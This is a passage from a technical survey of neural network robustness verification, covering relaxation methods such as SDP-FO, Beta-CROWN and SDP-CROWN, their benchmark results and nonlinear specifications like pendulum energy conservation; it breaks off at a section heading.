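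Their first experiment measured errors on the MNIST test set. The table gives the errors, in percent, for three networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 units. The exact solver had an hour per image, and a range means it ran out of time on some images.

| Training | ε | PGD attack | Exact solver | Best linear program | Wong and Kolter's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.37 | 20.43–48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |
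| Against PGD | 0.1 | 15.86 | 16.25–34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| On the dual bound | 0.1 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |

On the first two networks, the gap between the formula and the attack is 55 points, and the best linear program closes only about 10 points of it. A weak attack can't explain all of the remaining gap, because on the PGD-trained network the exact solver proved at least 65.6% of the images robust and the linear program proved only 38.4%. At least 27% of the test images are therefore robust but not certified by the relaxation.

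By contrast, the linear program's bound for the network trained on the dual bound is within three points of the true error. For another network trained this way, at ε = 0.3, exact solving closed almost the whole gap. The formula bounded the error at 66.85%, the linear program at 60.17% and the exact solver at 59.85%. But that network already misclassified 39% of clean images, so the better bound is of little practical use.

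The second experiment covered larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, including convolutional ones. For ten images from each dataset, Salman and colleagues searched for the largest radius each method could certify and the smallest at which PGD succeeded. On a normally trained convolutional CIFAR-10 network, the average radius was 0.0075 for the formula, 0.0085 for the best linear program and 0.020 for PGD. Across the CIFAR-10 networks, PGD's average radius was 1.4 to 2.4 times the linear program's, although the paper's text gives 1.5 to 2. On a PGD-trained MNIST network with nine hidden layers, the ratio was 4.5. This evidence is weaker than the first experiment's because the sample is tiny and nobody computed the true radii.

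### What the barrier rules out

Better solvers for the triangle relaxation can save time, but they cannot close the gap on networks trained without regard to it. Other relaxations can. One network in the first experiment, which Salman and colleagues list as PGD-trained, has the same clean error and exact-solver bounds as the one Raghunathan and colleagues trained with their semidefinite penalty, so the label is probably a mistake. The best linear program left 60% of its images uncertified, while its own semidefinite certificate leaves 35%. (Raghunathan and colleagues had reported 97% for the linear program on this network, and the reason for the difference is unclear.)

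Branch-and-bound solvers also get past the barrier, by splitting unstable units into cases. Training gets past it in a sense too, because a network can adapt until a loose relaxation is tight on it. Salman and colleagues acknowledged this and cited DeepMind's interval training, but they still expected tighter estimates to give better results "without a doubt". The paradox of certified training has since called that expectation into question.

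### Relaxing several neurons together

Gagandeep Singh and colleagues at ETH Zurich addressed the barrier the same year by relaxing small groups of neurons jointly. Two ReLUs have four combinations of phases. In each combination both units are linear, so the possible inputs and outputs form a polytope, a shape with flat sides. The joint relaxation is the smallest convex set containing all four polytopes.

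In the small network, z₁ + z₂ is at most 2 in each of the four cases. A linear inequality that holds on all four polytopes also holds throughout the joint relaxation, so the relaxation certifies the network with its exact margin of 0.5.

Relaxing a whole layer this way is impractical, because n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of phases. Singh and colleagues' k-ReLU framework therefore divides the layer into separate groups of k neurons, as *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) explains. PRIMA, a later method by Müller and colleagues, also produces linear constraints on a layer's inputs and outputs jointly. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) uses those constraints to tighten the bounds inside an exact search.

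### Relaxing one neuron over all its inputs

Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, got past the barrier while still relaxing one neuron at a time. The barrier applies to relaxations that treat the ReLU as a function of only the weighted sum a entering it. Tjandraatmadja's group, mostly at Google Research, relaxed the ReLU and the sum together, as a function of all the separate inputs.

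In the small network, the input to the first unit, x₁ + x₂, is 0 at both x = (0, 0) and x = (1, −1). The triangle relaxation bounds z₁ using only this sum, so it allows z₁ to reach 1 at both points. Any convex relaxation must allow z₁ = 1 at (0, 0), because that point is halfway between (1, 1), where z₁ = 2, and (−1, −1), where z₁ = 0. But (1, −1) is a corner of the box and doesn't lie between any other permitted points, so a relaxation that uses x₁ and x₂ separately can require z₁ = 0 there.

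The general upper bounds have a simple form. Suppose all weights wᵢ are positive and input xᵢ lies between Lᵢ and Uᵢ. For a set I of inputs, let s(I) be the weighted sum, including the constant, when the inputs in I are at their lower limits and all others at their upper limits. Choose I so that s(I) is at least 0 but becomes negative when one more input h joins the set. Then

z ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ) + s(I)(x_h − L_h)/(U_h − L_h),

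where the sum runs over I. For a negative weight, the two limits trade places.

For z₁, taking I = {2} gives s(I) = −1 + 1 = 0 and the bound z₁ ≤ x₂ + 1. The same choice for z₂ gives z₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding the two bounds gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2, so this relaxation is exact here too.

The number of these inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues showed how to find the most violated one in linear time. Their program solves the triangle relaxation, adds the most violated inequality for each neuron, and repeats this three times. The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method certified, with Singh and colleagues' published results in the third column. The last column counts the images that the network still classified correctly after a gradient attack.

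| Network | Triangle | Groups of neurons | All inputs of one neuron | Survived attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, six layers of 200, ε = 0.015 | 344 | 574 | 601 | 901 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, ε = 0.12 | 242 | 347 | 436 | 746 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, ε = 2/255 | 373 | 399 | 398 | 482 |

On the two MNIST networks, which had no adversarial training, adding the new inequalities certified about 75% to 80% more images than the triangle relaxation alone, but hundreds of images remained undecided. Across all seven networks tested, the linear program took 1.2 to 4.1 times as long with the extra inequalities.

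A faster version replaces only one upper line per neuron and needs no solver. It certified more images than the full triangle program on six of the seven networks, and on the six-layer one it took 25 seconds per image instead of 218. A well-chosen pair of lines can therefore be both faster and tighter than the best single-input relaxation. The two methods for getting past the barrier use different information, so a verifier could combine them.

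### Which functions a relaxation can bound exactly

These experiments used particular trained networks. A network with different weights can compute the same function and be easier to bound, so a further question is whether any network computing a given function can be bounded tightly. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, call a relaxation precise for a network if it gives the true range of outputs on every box of inputs. They studied continuous functions made of linear pieces, which are the functions ReLU networks compute.

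For any convex piecewise-linear function of one variable, the triangle relaxation is precise on suitable networks that compute it. This includes |x|, which interval arithmetic cannot analyze precisely. Relaxing several neurons jointly extends the result to all piecewise-linear functions of one variable.

With two variables, the triangle relaxation can already be too loose to bound max(x, y) exactly. The obvious network computes this function as y + ReLU(x − y). Let x range from 0 to 1 and y from 0 to 2, so that the ReLU's input lies between −2 and 1. At (1, 2) the input is −1 and the ReLU outputs 0, but the triangle allows values up to 1/3, so the upper bound is 2⅓ instead of 2. Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network for max(x, y) gets exact bounds from the triangle on every box. Yet evaluating the function at two corners of the box gives its exact range, because max(x,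 y) never falls when an input rises.

Relaxing this network's only unstable neuron over both inputs helps, because (1, 2) is a corner of the box. Grouping unstable neurons makes no difference here, since there is only one.

Even the tightest joint convex relaxation of each layer, however long it takes to compute, can give a loose lower bound. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives an example in which the first hidden layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1| from that layer's output (u₁, u₂), and the true minimum is 1. Any convex set containing (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains (1, 1), where the value is 0, so the lower bound is at most 0. Constraints on later layers can't exclude the midpoint because each one connects only neighboring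 layers.

Mao and colleagues prove that the relaxation error can be arbitrarily large. Relaxing any fixed number of consecutive layers together does not remove this limitation. Relaxing the entire network together would give the exact answer, but doing so is as hard as the original verification problem.

They also found that rewriting any ReLU network with a moderate number of extra ReLUs can make a joint relaxation of each layer exact without changing the network's function. The max example shows that no such rewriting works in general for the triangle, which relaxes each neuron separately. These theorems are about which networks exist, and they don't show that training would find them or that the joint relaxation would be fast enough to use.

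### Relaxations proposed in 2026

*Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) improves single-neuron bounds for activations other than the ReLU. It bounds an activation f from above by a line of slope m, shifted up by the largest value of f(x) − mx over the neuron's input range. This line is a valid bound for every m, so the method can search for the slope that gives the best final bound. It verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as earlier methods. The barrier still applies because the method relaxes each neuron separately, but the size of the gain suggests that earlier bounds for these activations were much looser than the barrier requires.

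Other proposals bring semidefinite constraints into faster methods. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses perturbations of limited Euclidean length. The first layer's weights turn the ball of allowed inputs into a tilted ellipsoid, which CROWN-type methods enclose in a box that can be far larger. Chiu's group keeps the ellipsoid and replaces the slow semidefinite condition with one that is easier to check. The bounds remain valid because the new condition is stricter.

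They tested the method on a PGD-trained convolutional MNIST network of the kind Salman and colleagues had used. At a Euclidean radius of 0.25, it certified 90.5% of images, taking about four seconds each, while at most 98.5% could be robust. α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that optimizes the slopes of its lower lines, certified none. Enclosing the Euclidean ball in a box puts α-CROWN at a particular disadvantage. These figures are also not comparable with the ℓ∞ results from 2019.

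*(DNN)²* (2026) tightens the semidefinite relaxation. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the product of any two is never negative either. A doubly non-negative relaxation therefore requires the matrix of these products to have no negative entries as well as no negative eigenvalues. The resulting bound matched the exact solver's answer in 95% of the test cases.

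## A memory-efficient semidefinite solver for networks not trained to be verified

The semidefinite relaxation that Raghunathan and colleagues published in 2018 gets past the linear-programming barrier, but standard solvers could run it only on networks with about a thousand units. In October 2020, Dathathri and colleagues published a solver for the same relaxation that handles convolutional networks with 10,000 to 20,000 units. The team came from DeepMind, Google Brain, Stanford and Berkeley, and included Raghunathan and DeepMind's Dvijotham. They called the solver SDP-FO, where FO stands for "first-order", meaning that it uses gradients but no second derivatives of the bound it minimizes.

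### Why verify a network nobody trained for it

Dathathri and colleagues call a network verification-agnostic if its training took no account of any verification method. One of their three reasons for wanting to verify such networks is that training for a bound rules out techniques that make networks resist attacks but leave them hard to verify. Another is that a company's production model may depend on a training pipeline that nobody can easily change.

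The last reason is that some specifications are themselves learned. Changes of lighting or skin tone in a photograph are hard to define precisely, so researchers have modeled them with a generative network, which turns a short list of numbers into a picture. The specification then allows small changes to that list. A proof has to cover the generative network as well as the classifier, so training only the classifier for verification is not enough.

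### From quadratic constraints to an eigenvalue

SDP-FO starts from the 2018 description of a ReLU (z ≥ 0, z ≥ x and z(z − x) = 0), together with a quadratic constraint for the limits on each unit. It replaces the equation with z(z − x) ≤ 0, which is enough because the two linear conditions already prevent the product from being negative. Every constraint is now an inequality, so its multiplier only has to be nonnegative.

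In the small network from earlier sections, the task is to bound z₁ + z₂, whose true maximum is 2. Give both ReLU products the multiplier γ, give the limits x₁² ≤ 1 and x₂² ≤ 1 the multipliers (γ + 1)/2 and γ/2, and leave out the other constraints. The Lagrangian is

z₁ + z₂ − γz₁(z₁ − x₁ − x₂) − γz₂(z₂ − x₁ + x₂) + ½(γ + 1)(1 − x₁²) + ½γ(1 − x₂²).

Its largest value over all real numbers is 1 + γ + 1/(2γ), which is an upper bound on z₁ + z₂ for every positive γ. At γ = 2 the bound is 3.25, too loose to prove the network robust. Any γ strictly between 0.5 and 1 gives a bound below 2.5, which is enough to prove robustness. The best choice, γ = 1/√2, gives a bound of 1 + √2, the optimum of the semidefinite program.

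These multipliers work because the terms in x₂² cancel once z₁ and z₂ take their best values. With a smaller multiplier on x₂² ≤ 1, the expression would grow without limit as x₂ grows. A solver searching for multipliers will often try such values, and it needs a valid bound for those too.

Dathathri and colleagues get one from an eigenvalue. They use the limits on each unit to rescale its value to the range from −1 to 1, and stack the number 1 and all the rescaled values into a vector y. The Lagrangian then has the form c + ½yᵀMy, where the number c and the symmetric matrix M depend on the multipliers. For any list κ of nonnegative numbers,

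yᵀMy = Σ κⱼyⱼ² − yᵀ(diag(κ) − M)y ≤ Σ (κⱼ + m).

Here m measures how far the smallest eigenvalue of diag(κ) − M lies below zero, and is 0 if no eigenvalue is negative. The inequality holds because no yⱼ² exceeds 1. The final bound is therefore

c + ½ Σ (κⱼ + m).

This bound has the same form as the one the Stanford group used to train networks for its first certificate, except that M now depends on the image and on multipliers that the solver can adjust. The search's only constraint is that the multipliers can't be negative, so after each gradient step the solver resets any negative one to zero. The solver can stop at any time. With the same limits on the units, the best possible bound equals the optimum of the 2018 program.

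The κ's are redundant in theory, since some best solution sets all but the first to zero. They help in practice because the sum includes m once for every unit, so in a network of 10,000 units, an eigenvalue of −0.001 adds about 5 to the bound. Positive κ's keep the eigenvalues from falling below zero early in the search.

### Eigenvectors without the matrix

Standard interior-point solvers need memory proportional to n⁴ for a network with n units. At 10,000 units, that is 10¹⁶ numbers, or about 10 petabytes even at one byte each. The matrix M alone would have 100 million entries. SDP-FO never stores M, and its memory grows only in proportion to n.

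The gradient of the bound depends on the eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue. The Lanczos method, which the Stanford group had also used in 2018, finds this eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by vectors. The Lagrangian consists of ordinary passes through the network's layers and simple operations on single units, so automatic differentiation can compute each product directly. Each product takes about twice the computation of one forward and backward pass. The program's core is about 100 lines of code and runs on the graphics processors that people use to train networks.

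Lanczos only approximates the smallest eigenvalue, and its error can make the bound invalid. For any vector v of length 1, vᵀ(diag(κ) − M)v is at least as large as the smallest eigenvalue, so an imperfect eigenvector makes m too small and the bound too low. Dathathri and colleagues accept this error during the search but compute the eigenvalue with a standard non-iterative routine before they report a certificate. On a large convolutional network this takes five minutes, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for Lanczos. On one CIFAR-10 network, the final computation changed the bound by 0.14 on average, while the average distance between the bound and the result of a PGD attack was 0.60. The approximation was therefore accurate enough to guide the search, but its error was too large to ignore in a proof.

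### What SDP-FO certified

The main experiments used two convolutional architectures, a small one with about 10,000 units and 200,000 weights and a large one with about 20,000 units and 2 million weights. The table gives accuracies in percent on 500 test images. "Mixed" training averages the losses on clean and attacked images. Networks marked "wide" were trained against perturbations of up to 4.4/255, about twice the test radius.

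| Dataset, ε | Network | Clean | Withstood PGD | SDP-FO | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | small, adversarial | 99.1 | 95.2 | 87.8 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | small, mixed | 74.2 | 53.0 | 39.6 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | small, mixed, wide | 67.8 | 55.6 | 47.8 | 26.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | large, adversarial | 80.3 | 64.0 | 32.8 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | large, adversarial, wide | 72.0 | 62.0 | 46.0 | 20.4 |

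The gap between SDP-FO and the attack is 7 points on MNIST but 31 on the large CIFAR-10 network without wide training. Dathathri and colleagues report that the gap widened in preliminary tests on even larger networks. Wide training roughly halves the gap but lowers clean accuracy. The choice of training method can therefore make a network much easier or harder to verify, even when the method isn't designed for verification.

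On smaller networks, the solver accounted for little of the gap between its bound and the attack's result. For ten images on a PGD-trained, fully connected MNIST network, a commercial solver found the exact optimum of the relaxation. SDP-FO's bound was on average 0.10 above that optimum, which was itself 0.80 above the attack's result. This check was not possible on the convolutional networks, so it is unclear how much of the gap there comes from the relaxation and how much from SDP-FO stopping before it reached the optimum.

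SDP-FO also certified more images than an exact solver with a time limit. On Salman and colleagues' PGD-trained network, which has two hidden layers of 100 units, SDP-FO certified 79.2% of images, and 84.0% withstood PGD. Dathathri and colleagues report that the exact solver certified 34.4%, but that number was Salman and colleagues' upper bound on the error, so the certified share should be about 65.6%.

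Certified training still gave stronger guarantees. At the same radii, DeepMind's interval-trained networks had reached certified accuracies of 97.8% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10, though on CIFAR-10 their clean accuracy was 10 points below that of the large adversarially trained network.

Running time was the greatest obstacle to using SDP-FO. Dathathri and colleagues report a maximum of about 15 minutes per instance for fully connected networks and 3 hours for convolutional ones, on one graphics processor. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) takes an instance to be one image and one rival class. On that reading, verifying a convolutional network could take 27 hours for an image with nine rival classes and 5,400 hours for 200 such images, although most instances finish sooner.

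### Faster proofs for the same networks

Beta-CROWN reached higher certified accuracy on the same networks in less than a minute per image. It splits unstable ReLUs into their two phases and computes CROWN-style linear bounds for each case that account for the splits. It is a complete verifier if given enough time, but Wang and colleagues stopped it early.

Seven of DeepMind's networks became a standard test for later verifiers. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (January 2025) has the highest figures in the table below. Its method, BICCOS, adds linear constraints that it infers during the search. All accuracies are in percent. The MNIST network was trained and tested at ε = 0.3, and the CIFAR-10 networks were tested at ε = 2/255.

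| Network | CROWN | SDP-FO | Beta-CROWN | BICCOS | Withstood PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small, adversarial | 1.0 | 43.4 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, small, adversarial | 35.5 | 39.6 | 44.0 | 49.0 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, small, adversarial, wide | 41.5 | 40.0 | 46.0 | 48.5 | 49.5 |
| CIFAR-10, small, mixed | 23.5 | 39.6 | 41.5 | 48.5 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10, small, mixed, wide | 38.0 | 47.8 | 50.5 | 56.0 | 57.5 |
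| CIFAR-10, large, adversarial | 21.5 | 32.8 | 46.5 | 54.5 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-10, large, adversarial, wide | 43.5 | 46.0 | 54.0 | 62.0 | 63.5 |

The SDP-FO figures come from 100 or 500 test images and the others from 200, so differences of a few points mean little, but the larger differences are clear. SDP-FO failed to prove robust about 30% of images that later methods did on the MNIST network, and about 20% on the large adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. BICCOS took less than 18 seconds per image on average.

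Wang and colleagues also compared the bounds directly on 100 random images for each of two networks. Beta-CROWN's bound was consistently tighter than SDP-FO's, after 3 minutes of computing instead of 178. The convex relaxation barrier still applies to each case in Beta-CROWN's search, but it matters less because the method can work through so many cases.

The CROWN column also makes the original CIFAR-10 results look less impressive. DeepMind's linear programs had certified 5.8% and 2.2% of images on the small mixed and large adversarial networks, where plain CROWN certifies 23.5% and 21.5% in under a second. A linear program with the same limits on the hidden units is always at least as tight as CROWN, so DeepMind must have used much looser limits. Most of the improvement on the large network, from 2.2% to 32.8%, was possible without a semidefinite program. But on MNIST at ε = 0.3, CROWN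 certifies almost nothing, and the semidefinite relaxation made a real difference.

Before BICCOS, *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) had improved on earlier verifiers on all seven networks by adding linear constraints from an integer-programming solver. So for ℓ∞ perturbations of these networks, it worked better to keep the easily computed linear bounds and strengthen them with case splits and cuts.

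### A semidefinite correction for linear bounds

Linear bounds are much looser against perturbations of limited Euclidean length, because CROWN-type methods enclose the ball of allowed perturbations in a box whose corners, in n dimensions, are √n times as far from the center as the ball's surface. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a small semidefinite program to remove much of this looseness.

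CROWN bounds a function from below by a linear function g·x + h, with h low enough that the bound holds throughout the box. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes g but uses the semidefinite program to find a higher h that is valid on the ball. The program's dual has a simple formula with only one free multiplier per layer, so no solver is needed.

For the function −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on the ball of radius 1 around the origin, CROWN uses slopes of −½ and an offset h of −1, which gives a lower bound of −1.71. SDP-CROWN raises h to −0.71 and gets a bound of −1.41, which is the true minimum, −√2. For a single layer of ReLUs and a ball around the origin, Chiu and colleagues prove that their h is the best possible for the given slopes, and that it can reduce the size of the offset by a factor of up to √n. They have no such guarantee for whole networks.

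On a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 units, SDP-CROWN certified 63.5% of 200 images at a Euclidean radius of 8/255, taking 73 seconds per image. At most 72.5% of the images could be robust. Beta-CROWN certified 5% and BICCOS 6%, and both took over four minutes per image. Chiu and colleagues report that full semidefinite solvers are still impractical above about 10,000 units.

These networks were not verification-agnostic, however, because Chiu and colleagues retrained every one to have a small Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast its outputs can change. Multiplying the limits for the separate layers was enough to certify 47.5% of images on the 65,000-unit network, far more than Beta-CROWN or BICCOS. Some of the architectures are DeepMind's, but the weights and the type of perturbation differ, so the results don't show how SDP-CROWN would do on the seven networks above.

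Chiu and colleagues could run a full semidefinite method on only one network, a small MNIST one. The full method certified 53% of images and SDP-CROWN certified 32.5%, while 54% withstood PGD. This result does not support their description of SDP-CROWN's bounds as also being close to those of full semidefinite methods. The full method took about 18 minutes per image, and SDP-CROWN took 2.5 seconds.

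### Second-order cones and cascades

Another way to save time is to enforce only part of the semidefinite condition. A matrix P with no negative eigenvalues satisfies

Pᵢⱼ² ≤ PᵢᵢPⱼⱼ

for every pair of rows i and j. In the geometric picture, where P contains inner products of vectors, this says that an inner product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths. Constraints of this kind define second-order cones, which solvers handle much faster than a condition on the whole matrix.

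Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, add these constraints to the triangle relaxation for a few selected products, at most 32 per hidden layer in their experiments. They prioritize unstable units with a wide input range and a strong influence on the margin. When all three methods use the same limits on the units, the result lies between those of the linear program and a semidefinite program that includes the same linear constraints.

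Their main test network seems to be the one the Stanford group trained for its first certificate. Several groups have verified it on MNIST at ε = 0.1, and the table gives the percentage of images each one certified.

| Reported by | Linear | Second-order cone | Semidefinite | Withstood PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues, 2018 | 3 | – | 80 | 85 |
| Dathathri and colleagues, 2020 | 39.5 | – | 85.2 | 86.4 |
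| Maleki and Adibi, February 2026 | 42 | – | 88 | 90 |
| Maleki and colleagues, October 2026 | 12.3 | 52.3 | 86.2 | 90.0 |

The semidefinite results agree fairly well, but the linear relaxation results range from 3% to 42%. Possible reasons include the choice of test images, whether the attacker may use invalid pixel values, and whether a group solved the linear program fully or used Wong and Kolter's formula. Loose limits on the hidden units cannot be the reason, because the network has only one hidden layer, where even interval arithmetic gives exact limits. The second-order result of 52.3% is a large improvement on the linear result of 12.3% but a much smaller one on 42%.

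The second-order program took 19 seconds per image, against 5.5 hours for the semidefinite program on the same processor. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) try to combine speed with the tightness of the semidefinite program by running the linear method first and using the semidefinite program only on images the linear method fails to certify. Unlike Wong and colleagues' cascade of networks, this cascade applies several verifiers to a single network, so a certificate from any of them is valid.

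The time saved depends on how many images the fast method can certify. On the Stanford network, the average time fell from 329 minutes to 191. On a network trained for the linear-programming bound, where the linear method alone certified 82% of images, the average fell to 59 minutes. Maleki and Adibi then cut these averages to 111 and 35 minutes by trying semidefinite programs with fewer constraints before the full one.

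Maleki and colleagues apply the cascade separately to each rival class, with the second-order program as the middle step. An image needs the semidefinite program only for the rivals that the faster methods cannot rule out, and the cascade stops as soon as all three methods fail to rule out a rival. With the reduced semidefinite programs, the cascade took 45 minutes per image and certified as many images as the semidefinite program alone. The 86% saving in time is relative to a slow baseline, though, since the Stanford group's own program needed only about 25 minutes per image in 2018.

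Maleki and colleagues also compared the second-order program with α,β-CROWN, the verifier built on Beta-CROWN, on convolutional networks they had trained for certification. The certified accuracies were within three points of each other, and the second-order program's was usually slightly higher. But α,β-CROWN was limited to two minutes per property and a graphics card with 12 GB of memory, and because it is a complete verifier, it could settle more cases with more time or memory. On CIFAR-10, the second-order program took about 305 seconds per image and α,β-CROWN about 120. Neither comparison included the seven DeepMind networks, on which BICCOS still has the best results of the methods compared here.

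## Specifications beyond small changes to an image

Almost every certificate described so far proves that small changes to an image leave the network's answer unchanged. The same relaxations can prove other properties, and for other kinds of data, because they bound a function of the outputs over a set of inputs, and researchers can change the function or the set. The groups at DeepMind, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon applied the relaxations to software projects, pendulums, movie reviews, lighting and networks with random weights.

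### Prediction switches and a shared budget

Dvijotham and colleagues tested their dual bound on two such tasks in 2018. In the first, a classifier repeatedly predicts whether a GitHub repository will have more than 40 commits (saved changes to the code) within 250 days. Its inputs include the time left and the progress toward 40 commits. An attacker may alter the inputs by up to 3% at every time step, and the goal is to bound how often the prediction can switch.

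The method first uses the dual bound to find which answers the attacker might be able to produce at each step. An answer counts as possible unless the bound rules it out. A dynamic program then works through the steps in order to find the sequence of possible answers with the most switches. Suppose both answers are possible at steps 1 and 3, only "yes" at step 2 and only "no" at step 4. The maximum is then two switches, as in no, yes, no, no. Because the dual bound is sound, this count may be higher than what the attacker can achieve, but never lower.

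DeepMind tested the method on 100 repositories that the classifier had not seen. Early predictions were easy to attack because the classifier had little information. The paper presents the results only as curves, which show the bound above the best attack found.

The second task uses two handwritten digits. A classifier reads both, and the attacker tries to push the sum of its answers as far as possible from the true sum. The perturbation sizes for the two images can total at most ε, so the attacker must choose how to divide ε between them. Suppose that making the network read a 3 as an 8 takes a perturbation of 0.04, that making it read a 1 as a 7 takes 0.07, and that no other misreading is possible. If ε is 0.1, the attacker can cause either misreading but not both, so the largest error is 6. Two separate certificates that each allowed the full 0.1 could not rule out an error of 11. On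 an adversarially trained sigmoid network, the bound was close to the best attack, but DeepMind shows this for only one randomly chosen pair of images.

### Convex-relaxable specifications

The dual bound is used to check conditions that are linear in the network's outputs. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) extended this kind of verification to many nonlinear conditions. Its motivating example is a self-driving car, whose vision system may safely mistake a dog for a cat but not a tree for another car. A specification that captures this difference must account for what the labels mean.

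Let f be the network, and let F(x, y) measure how badly an input x and an output y violate the specification. The specification holds if

F(x, f(x)) ≤ 0 for every x in the input set.

A specification is convex-relaxable if an efficient procedure can take its function F and the limits on x and y and return a bounded convex set that contains every point (x, y, z) with z = F(x, y). The verifier maximizes z over this set, with the triangle relaxation in place of each ReLU. As with the dual bound, a negative maximum proves that the specification holds.

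This differs from relaxing an unusual activation function because F can combine several outputs. Softmax, for example, turns class scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials, so every probability depends on every score.

### Energy in a learned pendulum

One of the specifications comes from physics. A pendulum with friction loses energy, so a network that predicts its motion should never predict a gain. If the pendulum has mass m, length l, height h and angular velocity ω, its energy is

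E = mgh + ½ml²ω²,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The network takes the current state and predicts the state a tenth of a second later. Writing the predicted values with a prime, the specification is E(h′, ω′) − E(h, ω) ≤ 0.

The height terms are linear and need no relaxation. The term −ω² doesn't either, since it is concave and the verifier is maximizing. The difficult term is +ω′². For ω′ between ℓ and u, the verifier uses the same limit as Stanford's second semidefinite relaxation:

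ω′² ≤ (ℓ + u)ω′ − ℓu.

This replaces the parabola with the straight line through its end points. The gap between the line and the parabola is at most (u − ℓ)²/4, so halving the range cuts the largest error to a quarter.

For example, in units where E = h + ½ω², a network that leaves h unchanged and multiplies ω by 0.9 changes the energy by −0.095ω², which is always a loss. If ω ranges from 1 to 2, the true maximum change is −0.095 and the relaxation gives −0.07, which is enough for a proof. If ω ranges from 1 to 3, the true maximum is the same, but the relaxation gives +0.10 and the proof fails. This network is linear, so all of the looseness comes from relaxing the specification.

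For general quadratic specifications, Qin and colleagues use a matrix of products with a semidefinite condition, as the Stanford group did, and add linear limits on each entry. They report verifying more test states with the semidefinite condition than without it, by 0.9 percentage points at small radii and 4.8 points at larger ones. In theory the condition should add nothing here, because the energy contains squares but no products of different variables. The gain may come from how the software handled the two versions.

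The pendulum network has 120 parameters. The pendulum's state has only three coordinates, so the researchers could compare the relaxation with a brute-force search over a grid of 239,000 points. With perturbations of up to 0.02 in the scaled coordinates, the grid search found no violation for 73.98% of test states, and the relaxation proved the specification for 70.00%. At 0.06, the gap grew to 22.05 percentage points. The grid search took about ten times as long, and this difference would grow quickly with more coordinates. A grid can miss violations between its points, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

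The paper compares two pendulum networks. Training penalized model A for errors in both energy and the predicted state, but model B only for errors in the predicted state. Model B was more accurate over a single step, with an average error of 0.054 against 0.072 for model A. But at a radius of 0.06, the verifier proved the energy specification for 64.16% of test states with model A and only 34.53% with model B. When the researchers fed each model's predictions back into it for 200 steps, model A's predicted pendulum stayed close to the simulated one and came to rest, while model B's kept swinging, a fault that verification had revealed but the usual test of accuracy had not.

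(The paper states that the comparison with the grid search used model A, but its numbers fit model B better. If the relaxation proved 64.16% at 0.06, the grid search would have to reach 86%, more than it reached at the smaller radius.)

### Labels with meanings, and sums of digits

The semantic specification concerns CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles. Qin and colleagues took the distance d(i, j) between two labels from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. A cat is 0.13 from a dog and 0.28 from an airplane. For an image of class i, they require the average distance under the network's predicted probabilities to stay below a threshold:

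Σ d(i, j) P(j | x) ≤ 0.23.

Multiplying by the denominator of the softmax leaves a weighted sum of exponentials of the class scores. The verifier bounds each exponential from above by the line joining the end points of its curve, and from below by tangents to the curve. This gives a linear program, which took 3 to 10 seconds per image on a network with 860,000 parameters.

For perturbations of up to 6/255, the share of images verified was within 0.9 percentage points of the share that withstood an attack. The researchers compared two networks. The one trained with more weight on robustness satisfied the specification on 93.5% of images, and the other satisfied it on 84.3%. They also mapped both networks' answers on a surface running through images of an airplane, a ship and a truck. The network trained with less weight on robustness was less consistent and gave answers such as bird, cat or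 frog between the vehicles.

These high percentages partly reflect a weak specification. It limits only the average distance, and no two labels are more than 0.28 apart, so a network can meet the threshold while giving an absurd answer, such as an 82% probability that an airplane is a cat and an 18% probability that it is an airplane.

For the sum of digits, Qin and colleagues require the expected error under the network's probabilities to be at most 1, whereas the bound in the 2018 task was on the worst error in the network's actual answers. In the main text, the gap between verification and attack for two digits is under 1.5 points at 2/255 and about 13 points at 6/255. The appendix gives 4.2 and 19.9 points for what seems to be the same test, and there the gap at 2/255 grows to 26.1 points with four digits. The researchers suspect that products of probabilities cause the looseness, since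 each digit adds a factor.

Some failures came from the network itself, since only 72.6% of examples with two digits and 53.3% of those with four met the specification even without perturbations. The relaxation was also loose for a specification that forbids a digit classifier from being almost completely certain, with a gap of 19.9 points at 2/255 and nearly 44 at 6/255.

### Similar words and typing errors

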